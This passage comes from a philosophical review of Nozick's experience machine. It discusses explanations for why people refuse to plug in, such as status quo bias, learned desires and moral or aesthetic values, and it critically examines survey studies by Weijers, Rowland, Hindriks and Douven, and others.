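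A further difficulty is that the people someone would stay for in the reversed scenario might not be real. A mother who learns that her children were part of the program may still want to go back to them. Perhaps she wants the experience of having a family, which would suit a mental state theory. Or she may go on loving them because she can't quite believe that they never existed. In Nozick's version, however, her children are real, and a perfect imitation of them would not be a substitute. If she refuses the machine for their sake, she cares about something besides how her life feels. So a refusal that shows attachment to particular people can also show that someone cares about reality.

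We still wouldn't know what kind of reason she had for refusing, because "attachment" covers both prudential and non-prudential reasons. She may think that life with her children is good for her, which is a prudential reason, or that they need her, which is a non-prudential one.

Some people may choose to stay in their present life because they can't decide. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, notes that Kolber, De Brigard and Weijers offered only two options, the machine and reality, so participants couldn't answer "don't know" or say how hard the choice was. Stevenson thinks that people who answer these questions are weighing gains and losses rather than reporting a direct intuition about what is good for them. If the gains and losses seem about equal, staying can be a sensible way to break the tie. De Brigard's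 50% could therefore include students who thought neither life was clearly better.

### How a desire for reality might have formed

Some hedonists argue that even if people refuse because they want contact with reality, and not because they want to keep their present lives, this desire is poor evidence about well-being. They think people want contact with reality only because it has helped make them happy.

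*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) bases its version of this argument on the work of the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. When something regularly makes a person happy, she comes to want it, and eventually she wants it for its own sake. For instance, someone might take up philosophy because she enjoys it, and later keep going even when it no longer makes her happy. Silverstein thinks that repeated unpleasant experiences would eventually wear this desire away.

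He combines this with an observation by the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick that people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to find it. People therefore learn from experience to care more about other things, such as friendship and autonomy, than about happiness.

On this account, people want contact with reality because they have learned that deception almost always ends in suffering. Deception in the experience machine would not lead to suffering, but the desire has become independent of its origin, so people still refuse to plug in. Silverstein therefore trusts our intuitions about what is good for us in everyday situations, but not in a case as fantastical as the machine. He also argues, more strongly, that if happiness is the source of all our desires, the best explanation is that only happiness is good for us in itself.

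Buscicchi objects that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, the theory that people are motivated only by pleasure. The experience machine seems to be a counterexample, because most people choose the less pleasant life outside the machine. A psychological hedonist would have to say that an unconscious desire for pleasure drives this choice, and there is no proof of that.

This objection is not quite fair to Silverstein, who says that people desire many things besides happiness. His claim is about where their desires come from, so he can accept that they knowingly choose less pleasure. But it is doubtful that *all* desires come from happiness. Children may learn to value the truth by imitating their parents, and some of our curiosity may be innate. Silverstein admits that Brandt's claim about a single source is controversial and that psychologists will have to settle it.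 He says his arguments require only that happiness be a large part of the source of our desires. That may be enough to raise a doubt about the desire for reality, but it doesn't establish his stronger conclusion, because the desire for reality could be one of the exceptions.

Unlike status quo bias, the learned desire for reality in Silverstein's account should make people want to leave a machine as well as refuse to enter one. De Brigard's results suggest that this desire can't be the whole explanation, since half of his students chose to stay when a luxurious real life was available. It may still have influenced the half who chose to leave.

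Buscicchi finds a weaker form of the idea more plausible, on which people refuse partly to avoid immediate discomfort. Nozick tells readers to ignore the distress they would feel just before entering the tank, but people put off going to the dentist even when they know it would be good for them. The thought of entering the tank could have a similar effect. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the refusal this explains.

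Hewitt (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, begins with a similar point, that a worry may still affect people's intuitions after philosophers tell them to ignore it. She suggests describing the machine in enough concrete detail to make the worry irrelevant. For example, instead of telling readers that the machine never fails, a philosopher could describe how it works and how millions of people have lived long, happy lives in it. Hewitt thinks people may then feel less negative about entering.

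Hewitt's account of the remaining resistance does not depend on the claim that all desires come from pleasure. She argues that, in the actual world, people may get more pleasure if they value other things for their own sake. A man who values his friends only for the pleasure they give him is likely to be a poor friend and to end up with less pleasure. A hedonist could therefore have good reason to encourage people to value friendship, and contact with reality, for their own sake.

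If that is right, people might well refuse the machine even if hedonism were true, so their refusal is weaker evidence against hedonism than it first appears. But it is not evidence for hedonism, because people would also refuse if contact with reality were good for them.

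## The view that refusals show moral and aesthetic values

A person can agree with the hedonist that life in the experience machine would be best for her and still refuse to enter it. She may think that entering would be irresponsible, or that there is nothing to admire in a life spent in a tank. If so, her refusal need not come from a bias, and she has no reason to take it back. Anyone who treats her refusal as a judgement about her own good is mistaken.

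### Choosing against one's own interest

This interpretation relies on the fact that people sometimes knowingly give up their own welfare. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, used this to argue against theories that define a person's self-interest as whatever she most wants to do when fully informed. He imagined a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college but has little besides a huge life insurance policy. The father kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and his sons finish college and lead happy lives.

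Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, fills in the alternative. If the father had lived, he would have felt guilty from time to time, got over it, and had a long and quite satisfying life. His sons would have done a little less well. He knew all this when he chose. It seems obvious that he made a sacrifice, but the theory implies that he did not:

1. He acted voluntarily, so he did what he most wanted to do.
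2. He was fully informed, so on this theory what he most wanted was best for him.
3. A sacrifice leaves a person worse off than he could have been, so his death was not a sacrifice.

The same reasoning would apply to everyone who has knowingly given something up for others. Heathwood quotes several philosophers of welfare who make this objection, including Stephen Darwall and L. W. Sumner. Sumner calls the theory a weak form of psychological egoism. Richard Brandt once defended a theory of this kind but came to accept the objection.

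The fact that the father got what he wanted doesn't show that he benefited. Overvold uses "want" for anything that moves a person to act, including a sense of duty, so in this sense everyone who acts voluntarily does what she wants. Some apparent sacrifices do benefit the person who makes them. Heathwood mentions people who are better off giving to charity because they would feel so guilty if they gave nothing. The father is different because his guilt would have passed.

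A desire theorist can accept all of this. Heathwood distinguishes two ways of using a person's desires to compare lives. One is to ask her which whole life she wants. The other, which he prefers, is to work out how well each life would satisfy the desires she would have while living it. The father wants the life in which he dies early, but the longer life would satisfy many more of his desires, so Heathwood can say it would have been better for him.

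Nozick's question requires a person to compare two whole lives, as does any pairwise judgement about how to live. So even philosophers who think welfare consists in getting what one wants have reason not to infer directly from her answer what is good for her.

However, the father's case is clearer than a refusal to enter the machine, because we can see what he lost and who gained. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who refuses the machine loses anything, and often nobody else gains. The argument from self-sacrifice therefore shows that people *could* refuse for non-prudential reasons, but we need to know their actual reasons to show that they do.

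### Duties and doing good

Duties to other people are the easiest reasons to find, because some people mention them when they refuse to plug into the experience machine. Buscicchi quotes one of Weijers's participants who said "I can't because I have responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in Löhr's 2018 study who said "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Buscicchi adds that common-sense morality treats plugging in as self-indulgent and values actually saving lives, not just the experience of saving them.

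Nozick tried to exclude such answers by making the machines available to everyone. Silverstein thinks this works, because if hedonism is true, we can do nothing for other people that the machines can't. But many readers do not believe hedonism. A father who thinks his daughter would lose something by entering a machine won't be reassured that one is available for her. He may want her to grow up in the real world, and think he should be there with her. Nozick's instruction therefore works best for readers who already think the machine would be good for the people they care about.

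Even a hedonist may have a moral reason to stay out of the experience machine. Buscicchi considers a utilitarian who wants to maximize total happiness. She would add one blissful life by entering, but two by staying out and persuading two other people to enter. She should therefore enter only after everyone else has, and only if she has no obligations to future generations.

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer extend the moral explanation to comparisons of two lives that feel the same. Buscicchi reports their argument that the real life is morally better because it contributes something to the world and the machine life does not. On their account, people mistake this moral difference for a difference in how well each life went for the person who lived it.

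Lin's comparison does not rule this out, because the man outside the machine may still do a lot of good. We could test the explanation by making the two lives equally useful. Suppose doctors who study Polly's brain find a cure that helps as many people as her twin Molly helps in the real world. If readers still think Molly was better off, the good she did can't be the whole explanation.

Kagan's deceived businessman already provides a rough test. His family and neighbours use him for their own gain, so he may well benefit other people as much as the man whose family loves him. Yet people tend to think his life went worse. Their contributions to the world do not explain this judgement very well, although a reader might take into account that his firm's coming bankruptcy would hurt his employees.

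De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cannot say that every refusal is reasonable. In *O dwóch zarzutach przeciwko hedonizmowi*, a Polish article on two objections to hedonism, De Lazari-Radek says her book with Singer argues that pleasure is the only right thing to aim at. On that view, a person may have a good reason to stay out of the machine if this makes others happier, but she is making a mistake if it makes no difference to anyone else's happiness.

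### The admirable life

Silverstein thinks that Nozick's instruction removes moral value from the question but leaves aesthetic and perfectionist value. A life has aesthetic value if it is attractive or admirable, and perfectionist value to the extent that it develops what is central to human nature. Karl Marx, for example, thought that human beings are by nature productive and social, but someone floating in a tank produces nothing and meets nobody. A reader could find such a life unworthy of a human being and still think the person living it is doing very well.

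How much perfectionist value a life in the machine lacks depends on what human nature is. Silverstein notes the philosopher Thomas Hurka's suggestion that if human nature consists in rational activity, as Aristotle thought, such a life might not lack perfectionist value. A woman who spends her days in the machine proving theorems is still reasoning. So perfectionism alone doesn't give everyone a reason to refuse.

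In a 2003 workshop draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered* (published in 2006), Crisp tries to explain why people value real accomplishment so highly. Other people's attitudes shape our values from an early age. Hunter-gatherers who achieved more probably received a larger share of goods, along with esteem and status. If this is right, people may have come to value accomplishment largely because it earned the approval of others, and not because it was good for the person who achieved it.

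Crisp admits that there is an evolutionary story about pleasure too. But he thinks pleasure is in a stronger position, because all human beings have sought it, whereas some cultures do not share the individualism behind Nozick's values. However, how widely a value is held does not establish whether it is prudential or correct. The evolutionary story about esteem is also speculative. It increases the likelihood that people admire accomplishment for reasons unconnected with the achiever's welfare, but it does not show that accomplishment is worth nothing to her.

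His more interesting argument is about perspective. Writing *War and Peace* is a huge achievement by human standards, but it looks small beside creating a universe. If everyone were about as clever as Einstein, doing physics at his level might not seem so valuable. Enjoyment does not depend on comparison in this way, since a pleasant afternoon is no less pleasant because someone else had a better one.

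This suggests that the value people see in accomplishment is partly admiration, which depends on comparison, though it may not be admiration alone. A woman who finishes her first marathon in last place impresses nobody, but it is natural to think that finishing was good for her, and not only because she enjoyed it.

Crisp also gives an example that involves no deception. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77, or that of an oyster, which contains only mild pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. An angel then offers to change the soul's desires so that it would intensely enjoy being an oyster. Crisp thinks a hedonist must accept that the oyster's life could then be better for the soul. He suggests we resist this partly because we think creativity is valuable in itself, whether or not anyone enjoys it. If that is why people prefer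 Haydn's life, they may prefer real life to the machine for a similar reason.

Hedonists who use this explanation have to decide whether the refusal is reasonable. In the draft, Crisp says that hedonism about well-being is consistent with moral and aesthetic values that are not about anyone's welfare. But according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2006 book *Reasons and the Good* holds that only facts about welfare give people ultimate reasons. This seems to mean that a life can be beautiful without its beauty being an ultimate reason to live it. People who refuse the machine because it is ugly would then be responding to a real value but not to a good reason. A hedonist who thinks they are right to refuse needs to allow for ultimate reasons that are not about welfare.

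### A different change for each value

These explanations are easy to run together because they all predict that people will refuse. They predict different things when the scenario changes.

| What the person cares about | Why she refuses | A change that would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to particular people | Her son needs her | She has no dependants and has made no promises |
| Making a difference | She ought to do some good in the world | Her life in the machine helps others as much as her real life would |
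| Honesty | It is wrong to deceive oneself on purpose | She knows throughout that she is in a machine |
| An admirable or beautiful life | There is nothing to admire in a life spent in a tank | Her achievements in the machine take real skill and courage |
| Knowing about the people she loves | She wants to find out what becomes of them | The machine gives her true news of them |

A change that removes one reason often leaves another in place. Finding a loving new home for the son may satisfy a mother who is worried about his care, but not one who thinks she should bring him up herself. The doctors who study Polly's brain make her life as useful as Molly's, but Polly has not done anything for anyone, so a reader may still admire her less. Crisp's shared machine would give her the chance to be brave and kind to real people, but she would still be wrong about where she was.

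Some changes to the scenario also affect how pleasant the machine is. If people in the scenario remember entering the machine, the researcher has to specify that life in it is still more pleasant than reality. Otherwise, people who refuse may just be avoiding a less enjoyable life.

Honesty can explain why someone refuses to enter the machine, but it does much less to explain why Polly's life seems worse than Molly's. Scientists took Polly away at birth, so she never deceived herself. A reader who thinks self-deception is wrong may blame the scientists, but has no reason to think badly of Polly.

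The last row of the table comes from Hawkins, who points out that Nozick's instruction covers altruistic desires but not curiosity. People often want to know things even when the knowledge is bad for them. This desire need not rest on a moral or aesthetic judgement, so the non-prudential reasons for refusing are more varied than the name of this view suggests. Removing every value on a list would therefore not prove that the remaining refusals were prudential, because the list might be incomplete.

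### Whether the life is worse for the person

If readers still say that the machine life is worse for the person who lives it when nobody else is affected, that is the most direct evidence against the moral and aesthetic view. The philosopher James Griffin made this judgement about his own life. In a passage that Silverstein quotes, he says that he prefers contact with reality because it "would make for a better life for me to live", not because it would be morally or aesthetically better, or more noble.

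Silverstein replies that Griffin gives no argument for this, and that our intuitions about welfare are so closely tied to our intuitions about what is admirable that we may not be able to separate them. He thinks people who keep the distinction firmly in mind may find it less objectionable to say that life in the machine is good for the person living it. He quotes Sumner's suggestion that the lesson of the machine may be that "welfare tracks only one dimension of the value of a life". But Silverstein accepts that some of the intuition against the machine remains.

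Griffin could have misread his own intuition, but we need some evidence that people do make this mistake. The answers about husbands and sons don't provide it, because those people were explaining a choice, not judging how well a life would go for someone. Studies of the ordinary concept of happiness, which seems to include moral judgements, are more relevant. If people can't separate welfare from other values, hedonists have a problem too. Perhaps we think pleasure is good for people partly because we find a cheerful life attractive.

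Hawkins is more confident that the comparison between Molly and Polly isolates welfare. She says that since nobody has to choose, our desires for things other than welfare cannot interfere. This removes the influence of the wish to look after one's children or find out what becomes of them. But a reader can still admire Molly's life more, and that admiration can affect their judgement even when they have no choice to make.

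Critics of hedonism ask readers to judge only that Polly was slightly worse off than Molly, and a little admiration for Molly's real achievements might be enough to produce that judgement.

Overvold proposed that a desire is about a person's own welfare only if it is for something that could not happen unless the person existed. On this rule, the father's desire that his sons thrive is not part of his self-interest, because they could thrive without him. A desire to write a novel would count, but so would a desire to live an admirable life or to keep one's own promises, and keeping promises looks more like a matter of duty. Heathwood objects that the rule also leaves out too much. If someone's greatest wish tonight is that her team win, and it wins, the evening has surely gone well for her in at least that respect, even though the team could have won without her.

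Welfare and admirableness are clearly different in some cases. The father's early death may be admirable, but it was bad for him. Crisp gives a simpler example: the end of his headache is good for him, while a beautiful world that nobody ever sees might be good without being good *for* anyone. However, this distinction does not tell us which kind of value Polly's life lacks. Perfectionists about well-being think that developing one's human nature itself makes a life good for the person living it. They can agree with Silverstein that the machine life lacks perfectionist value and conclude that it is worse for Polly.

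Crisp tries to separate what is admirable in a life from what is good for the person living it. He imagines a woman, R, who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, has all the virtues and runs her own life, but feels neither enjoyment nor suffering. He doubts that this life has any value for her. If he is right, R's achievements are admirable but do her no good, and the same may be true of Molly's, apart from the pleasure they gave her.

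But R's life might be worthless to her even if hedonism is false. Hawkins describes Sumner's theory of well-being, in which a person must be happy to be doing well, but her happiness counts in full only if it reflects values that are really her own and does not depend on false information. R isn't happy, so she is not doing well. Polly is happy, but her happiness depends on false beliefs, so she is doing less well than Molly. Crisp's draft contains a challenge to combinations of this kind: if something can add to a person's welfare when she enjoys it, why can't it do so on its own? One answer is that some things are good only in combination, as salt improves a soup but is unpleasant by itself.

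Readers' feelings about Polly may be a better guide. Many would probably pity her, and we usually pity people who have missed something that would have been good for them. We don't pity a contented man just because he has done nothing remarkable. This suggests the judgement about Polly is at least partly about her welfare. A hedonist can reply that readers imagine how Polly would feel if she learned the truth, and pity her for a shock she never had.

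## What people choose when the scenario is cleaned up

If people refuse the experience machine because they are attached to their present lives, more of them should accept it when neither life on offer is their present one. If they refuse out of duty, more should accept when nobody depends on them. Since 2011, philosophers have given students and paid survey participants cleaned scenarios, rewritten to remove one or more confounds. The share choosing the machine has ranged from 10% to 68%.

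Weijers (2014) gave students Nozick's original text and several revisions of it. Rowland changed one of these revisions so that life in the machine was no more pleasant than real life. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared a machine with a pill. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) tested what happens when a person's family and friends have entered machines of their own.

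| Study and scenario | Participant decides for | Starting point | Equal pleasure? | Question | Sample | Chose machine or pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers 2014, Nozick's text | Self | Reality | No, machine is better | Whether to plug in | 79 students | 16% |
| Weijers 2014, Boris | A stranger | Half his life in each | No, machine is better | "What is the best thing for Boris to do for himself" | 77 students | 55% |
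| Rowland 2017, Boris | A stranger | Half his life in each | Yes | Same as above | 81 paid online participants | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven 2018, machine | Self | Reality | No, machine is better | Whether to accept | Survey participants | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven 2018, pill | Self | Reality | No, pill is better | Whether to accept | Survey participants | 53% |
| Weijers 2018, first version | Self | Reality | No, machine is better | "What is the best thing for you to do for yourself" | 140 paid online participants | 42% |
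| Weijers 2018, family version | Self | Reality, with family and friends in machines | No, machine is better | Same as above | 101 paid online participants | 68% |

In three of these rows, people decide whether to leave an ordinary real life for a more pleasant one in a machine, and 16%, 29% and 42% accept. Differences in wording and respondents can apparently shift the result by more than 20 points, so comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies.

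### Why students refused Nozick's machine

In August 2012, Weijers handed out surveys in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student responded to one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 text, 66 chose reality. The philosophy and marketing students' answers did not differ significantly.

The students also wrote down their reasons. Buscicchi reports that 34% of those who refused showed imaginative resistance, meaning they rejected something the scenario told them to assume. Some worried, for example, that the machine would break down or be less blissful than promised. Philosophers do this too. In 2016, Bramble argued that artificial intelligence was too primitive for the machine to supply the pleasures of love and friendship, although Nozick tells readers to assume the machine could.

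Another 10% of those who refused showed what Weijers calls overactive imagination, adding things the scenario does not contain. His examples include students who found the machine "scary or unnatural". Buscicchi thinks it is unfair to discount "unnatural", since one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing was that the machine limits us to a man-made reality.

Most students still refuse when these misreadings are excluded. If we discard the refusals in both groups, along with the 9% who disliked having to leave the machine every two years, and assume that no student belongs to more than one group, about 31 of the 66 refusals remain, compared with 13 acceptances. This means 70% of the remaining students refuse. The estimate favours acceptance, because it keeps every acceptance, including any that came from a misreading.

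But Weijers points out that the reasons people write down may not be the ones that led to their choices. A student biased towards her present life is unlikely to know it, so she won't list it as a reason. To find such a bias, researchers have to change the scenario and see whether the answers change.

### A stranger who has lived both lives

Weijers's best-known revision is about a stranger called Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, switching regularly without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing.

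Participants imagine they have tried a machine and found it vastly more enjoyable and varied than real life. They are asked to ignore the effects on Boris's family, friends and society, and assume that the machines always work perfectly. They then say what the best thing is for Boris to do *for himself*.

Of 77 participants, 42 (54.5%) favoured the machine. (Rowland gives the sample as 82, but no whole number out of 82 is 54.5%, and Weijers's own notes give 77.) With so few participants, this result is compatible with a true share between about 43% and 65%, so it does not establish that most people favour the machine for Boris. Weijers claims only that his scenario provides no strong evidence for or against mental state theories.

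The Boris scenario removes several confounds: neither life is the status quo, participants have nothing of their own to lose, and there are no two-yearly breaks. But it also adds some, since participants do not know what Boris cares about and may recommend pleasure because nearly everyone likes it, even if they would choose reality for themselves. Löhr, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), notes that some people who refuse the machine would advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

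Boris's past is another problem. Nearly all his worst experiences happened in reality, so participants may infer that his real life is miserable, although Nozick did not want readers to compare the machine with a terrible life. Boris's friendships and projects are also split between reality and the machine, so someone who values an undeceived life might think he has already lost much of it, whatever he does now. Weijers accepts that he may have unintentionally introduced new biases.

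### How much of the change comes from the status quo

It is tempting to credit the whole rise from 16% to 55% to the removal of status quo bias, but Weijers changed other things as well. In his 2018 slides, Weijers divides the rise into three steps:

1. Rewriting Nozick's text to reduce irrelevant factors, while still asking people about themselves, added 16 points.
2. Asking about a stranger who has the offer of a place in a machine added 12 points.
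3. Giving the stranger a life already split between the machine and reality added another 12.

These figures are approximate. The slides label them "2011/2014", and their total of 40 points is slightly more than the 38-point difference between the two published results.

Only the third step targets the status quo directly. Asking about a stranger probably also weakens people's attachment to their own lives, but it adds uncertainty about what the stranger values. The evidence that the third step changes people's choices is not conclusive. In the 2011 round of the survey, 60% (75 of 124) chose the machine for the Boris with the split life and 48% (45 of 93) for the ordinary stranger. Weijers gives a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.051, so if splitting Boris's life made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about one time in twenty.

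Weijers also changed the question. Nozick asks readers whether they would plug in, which lets them weigh every kind of reason, while Weijers asks what is best for Boris to do for himself. The new wording probably came in with the first step, since his 2018 version about oneself also uses it. Someone who refuses Nozick's offer for moral or aesthetic reasons could still say that the machine is best for Boris. We would expect the rise from 16% to 55% if people had such reasons, but also if they were attached to the status quo.

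To separate these explanations, researchers could ask some participants Nozick's question about Boris and others Weijers's question about themselves, without changing anything else. If the wording matters most, people should be much more willing to call the machine best for themselves than to say they would enter it.

Comparing the 2011 and 2012 rounds also gives a rough test of one of Nozick's own reasons, that people want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. The 2011 scenario said that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", while Weijers's 2012 version said it only *felt* as if they did. If real agency mattered a great deal to participants, the machine should have become much less popular. Its share fell from 60% to 55%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. But only a few phrases in a long text changed, and some participants may have missed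 them.

### When the machine is no more pleasant

Rowland keeps Boris and his split life but removes the machine's advantage. In his version, half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences have happened in the machine and half in reality, and Boris will be equally happy whichever he chooses. So that neither life is the default, Rowland adds that Boris will not continue living unless he actively chooses one. Rowland also stresses that the machine is extraordinarily safe and will not malfunction.

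Of 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 73 said that Boris should choose the real life. Judging by their explanations, seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

Participants could not answer that the choice made no difference. Buscicchi argues that this "severely undermines" the study. Rowland replies that participants explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said they would have ticked a "no difference" box. Most wrote that reality matters in itself. Indifferent people should also have ticked the two boxes about equally often. Only eight people ticked the machine, so at most about sixteen would have been indifferent, and probably far fewer.

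The last part of the reply is weak because the freebie problem would lead nearly indifferent people to tick reality rather than split evenly. The written explanations are harder to dismiss, and they make Buscicchi's verdict seem too harsh. However, people who write that reality matters have not said how much it matters.

Another problem with making the options equally pleasant is that when they differ in only one respect, participants can easily guess what the researcher is interested in and may look for a reason why it matters. In Weijers's version, participants instead have to weigh reality against something else that people obviously want.

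### Why both Boris results can be right

In one survey 55% choose the machine for Boris, compared with 10% in the other. Rowland explains this apparent conflict the same way as De Brigard's results: reality and pleasure are both good for us, but pleasure counts for more. The article calls this view Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism.

In Rowland's survey the machine offers no extra pleasure, so anyone who values reality at all chooses it. In Weijers's survey the machine offers a great deal of extra pleasure, so only people who value reality more than that pleasure choose reality. If the two groups of participants were alike, about 45% of people would value reality more than the extra pleasure, and about 10% would give reality no value or would have misunderstood. The remaining 45% would value reality, but less than the extra pleasure, so they would choose reality in Rowland's survey and the machine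 in Weijers's.

Weijers surveyed students and Rowland surveyed online workers, so these shares are only illustrative. The middle group is also very mixed, since it could include a man who thinks reality matters almost as much as bliss and a woman who is nearly certain that reality is worthless but would choose it if she lost no pleasure by doing so. None of the scenarios in the table distinguishes these two people, but researchers could do so by offering machines that are slightly, moderately and vastly more pleasant than reality and finding the point at which each person switches.

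Weijers and Nicholls say that with "clean" scenarios it is false that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality. They are right if the machine offers much more pleasure, as it does in the argument they criticise. But this doesn't show that reality is unimportant to people. In the Boris survey, 45% thought he should, for his own sake, give up a vastly more enjoyable life for a real one, and a hedonist has to explain their answers too.

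### A machine and a pill

Hindriks and Douven thought Nozick's machine might put people off because it is artificial and invasive. They compared it with an "experience pill" and also tested a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. Buscicchi reports that 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the experience pill.

The pill version removes the tank and the electrodes, and everyone is familiar with swallowing a tablet. But Buscicchi points out that the pill changes how people feel without changing their perception of the world, perhaps as cocaine or amphetamines do. Someone who takes it still meets her real friends and does her real job. He concludes that people are now choosing between pleasure and having feelings that suit their circumstances, rather than between pleasure and reality.

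The pill's popularity is therefore poor evidence that the technology put people off the machine. A woman who cares deeply about contact with reality could refuse the machine and accept the pill, because it lets her keep most of what she wants. A fairer test would be a pill that puts people into a lifelong dream, since it would remove the machinery but keep the illusion.

About 47% of people refused the pill, although it would have left them in the real world. Some may have been thinking of addiction, a confound that the pill adds. Others may think it would be wrong, or bad for them, to feel cheerful at a funeral. Such reasons could also have influenced people who refused the machine, so refusing it does not necessarily show a preference for contact with reality.

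### When family and friends have already entered

In October 2018, Weijers presented two new surveys on how much relationships matter. He was responding to Basil Smith's argument that people may rationally hold on to the particular people in their lives. Weijers notes that Nozick does not make clear whether someone could keep experiencing existing relationships inside the machine.

In the first survey, participants imagine that it is 2062 and they are offered a permanent place in a machine they have already tried. Each machine serves one person, so they would meet no real people inside, but they would seem to meet enhanced versions of all their favourite people. They would be free of illness and disability. If they decline, they will never get another offer. Of 140 participants, 42% said that accepting was the best thing to do for themselves.

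The second survey adds that all the participants' family, friends and dependants have accepted places in machines of their own. Participants will have no further contact with them, inside or outside a machine, but a machine would give them the experience of it. The share who accepted rose by 26 points to 68% of 101 participants, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share of participants who stayed out fell from 58% to 32%. This confuses the number of people who choose reality with the value they give it. If many participants were nearly indifferent, a small drop in the value of staying out could have changed a quarter of the answers.

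It is also unclear whether relationships were responsible. A father whose daughter is in a machine has lost her company, but she no longer needs him either, so the second version removes duties as well as relationships. Weijers told participants to ignore the effects on their families, but some people can't or won't. The story also shows that everyone participants trust has accepted the offer, which makes the machine look safe and entering it look respectable.

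Staying out has also become lonelier and less pleasant, so a hedonist would expect more people to enter for that reason alone. To separate these influences, researchers could write a version in which the family has left for a distant planet and can't be reached. This would remove the relationships and most of the duties without showing anyone else accepting a machine. If acceptance still rose to about 68%, the example set by others could not be the main explanation.

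Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, returned to the same data and asked why 32% still refused. They might value reality itself, the chance of new relationships with real people, or familiar places. He imagined a world where every other human being has gone. You can stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that continues your old relationships, and both lives will be equally pleasant. He expected people to choose the machine, and concluded that reality matters less than other people do. But he gave no survey results for this thought experiment, and readers may also find it hard to believe that life as the last human being would be just as pleasant.

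The survey results in both sets of slides seem to be unpublished, so they probably haven't been peer reviewed by a journal. Weijers's *Curriculum Vitae*, last updated in January 2026, lists both talks, but none of his publications has a title that suggests it reports these surveys.

### Who is more willing to enter

In the first version of the 2018 surveys, people were more likely to enter if they were interested in virtual reality, scored higher on a measure of closed-mindedness, or had felt depressed during the past week. Each extra point on the depression question went with about 42% lower odds of staying out. Weijers warns that he tested many characteristics without correcting for their number, so some of these links may be due to chance.

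The link with depression is at least easy to understand, because someone who feels bad in reality has more to gain from a machine. Buscicchi thinks it is reasonable for a person with chronic depression or pain to want to plug in, but Nozick's question is about an average life. People's own circumstances therefore affect their answers when they decide for themselves. The Boris scenario avoids this, but participants have to judge Boris's circumstances instead.

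In both surveys, people who described their relationships as supportive and rewarding were *more* likely to enter, once Weijers controlled for their answers to some other questions. This makes some sense in the family version, where they had the most to regain from a simulation, but it is puzzling in the first version, where their real relationships were still available. The pattern may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that people refuse mainly for the sake of the relationships they have.

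### What the scenarios leave open

No scenario can describe two whole lives, so participants must fill in the gaps. One of the most important gaps is whether anyone else in the machine is conscious. A participant who imagines Boris sharing a virtual world with other real people can choose the machine for him and still think a solitary illusion would be terrible. The 2018 surveys fill this gap by specifying that each machine serves only one person. The Boris scenario leaves it open, which could be one reason why a larger share of participants choose the machine there than in the first 2018 survey.

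Participants also have to decide how mistaken a person in the machine is. She is wrong about where she is but could be right about a great deal inside the simulation. If she studies the fish in a simulated lake, she may learn how they behave, or the machine may give her false results about the lake as well. The second case deprives her of much more knowledge. It also matters whether she knows she is in a machine, and in most of the scenarios she doesn't.

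The scenario needs to describe the real alternative in as much detail as the machine. Participants need to know how pleasant it is, who will be there, and whether they could do any good in it. De Brigard's participants, who had to imagine that their present lives were simulations, might have wondered how bad reality must be if a machine meant to provide bliss had given them these lives.

Finally, the terms of the choice differ. Participants in Weijers's and Rowland's surveys imagine having tried a machine, but Nozick's readers have to take its quality on trust. Nozick's 1974 machine lets people out every two years, whereas Boris's choice is for life. A person might be willing to spend every other month in a machine but refuse to move in permanently. Someone who expects to lose most of her memories or personality may regard entering as a kind of death, a concern unrelated to whether reality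 is good for her.

### Students and people in other countries

Many of the participants were students at English-speaking universities, who may not be typical. Weijers finds some reassurance in a survey by Smith, who put a version of De Brigard's reversed scenario to a more varied group from two countries. There, 71% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students. Weijers thinks the wording could explain most of the difference, because Smith put more emphasis on having to start a new life in reality.

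Evidence from China is harder to compare. In a 2021 study, which Buscicchi describes as the first of its kind at a Chinese university, Inglis imagined a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high, like heroin, without any virtual world. Only 5.3% of participants agreed that this would be a good future that we should want to achieve.

Inglis hoped that putting everyone in a machine would reduce the influence of moral concerns, since nobody would be left outside needing help. Buscicchi suspects it may do the opposite, because people tend to think moral rules apply to everyone, and the question is now about the future of the world. Participants may also have imagined that the machine would be boring, or found its pleasure disgusting. The 5.3% therefore does not show that Chinese participants value reality more than Weijers's students, 16% of whom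 accepted Nozick's machine. To compare the countries, researchers would have to give both groups the same scenario and question.

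## Whether people answer the welfare question they are asked

Careful wording, such as Weijers's question about what is best for Boris to do *for himself*, helps only if people answer the question they are asked. A participant who finds life in a machine contemptible may say that it would be bad for Boris, even though contempt is not a judgement about Boris's welfare.

### Whether philosophers do better

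Löhr gave several versions of the experience machine thought experiment to philosophers and laypeople to test the expertise defence, which holds that only philosophers' intuitions about such cases should count. Geist (2024), in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, explains that philosophers might deserve this trust because they understand better what is valuable, or because they are less swayed by irrelevant features of a scenario.

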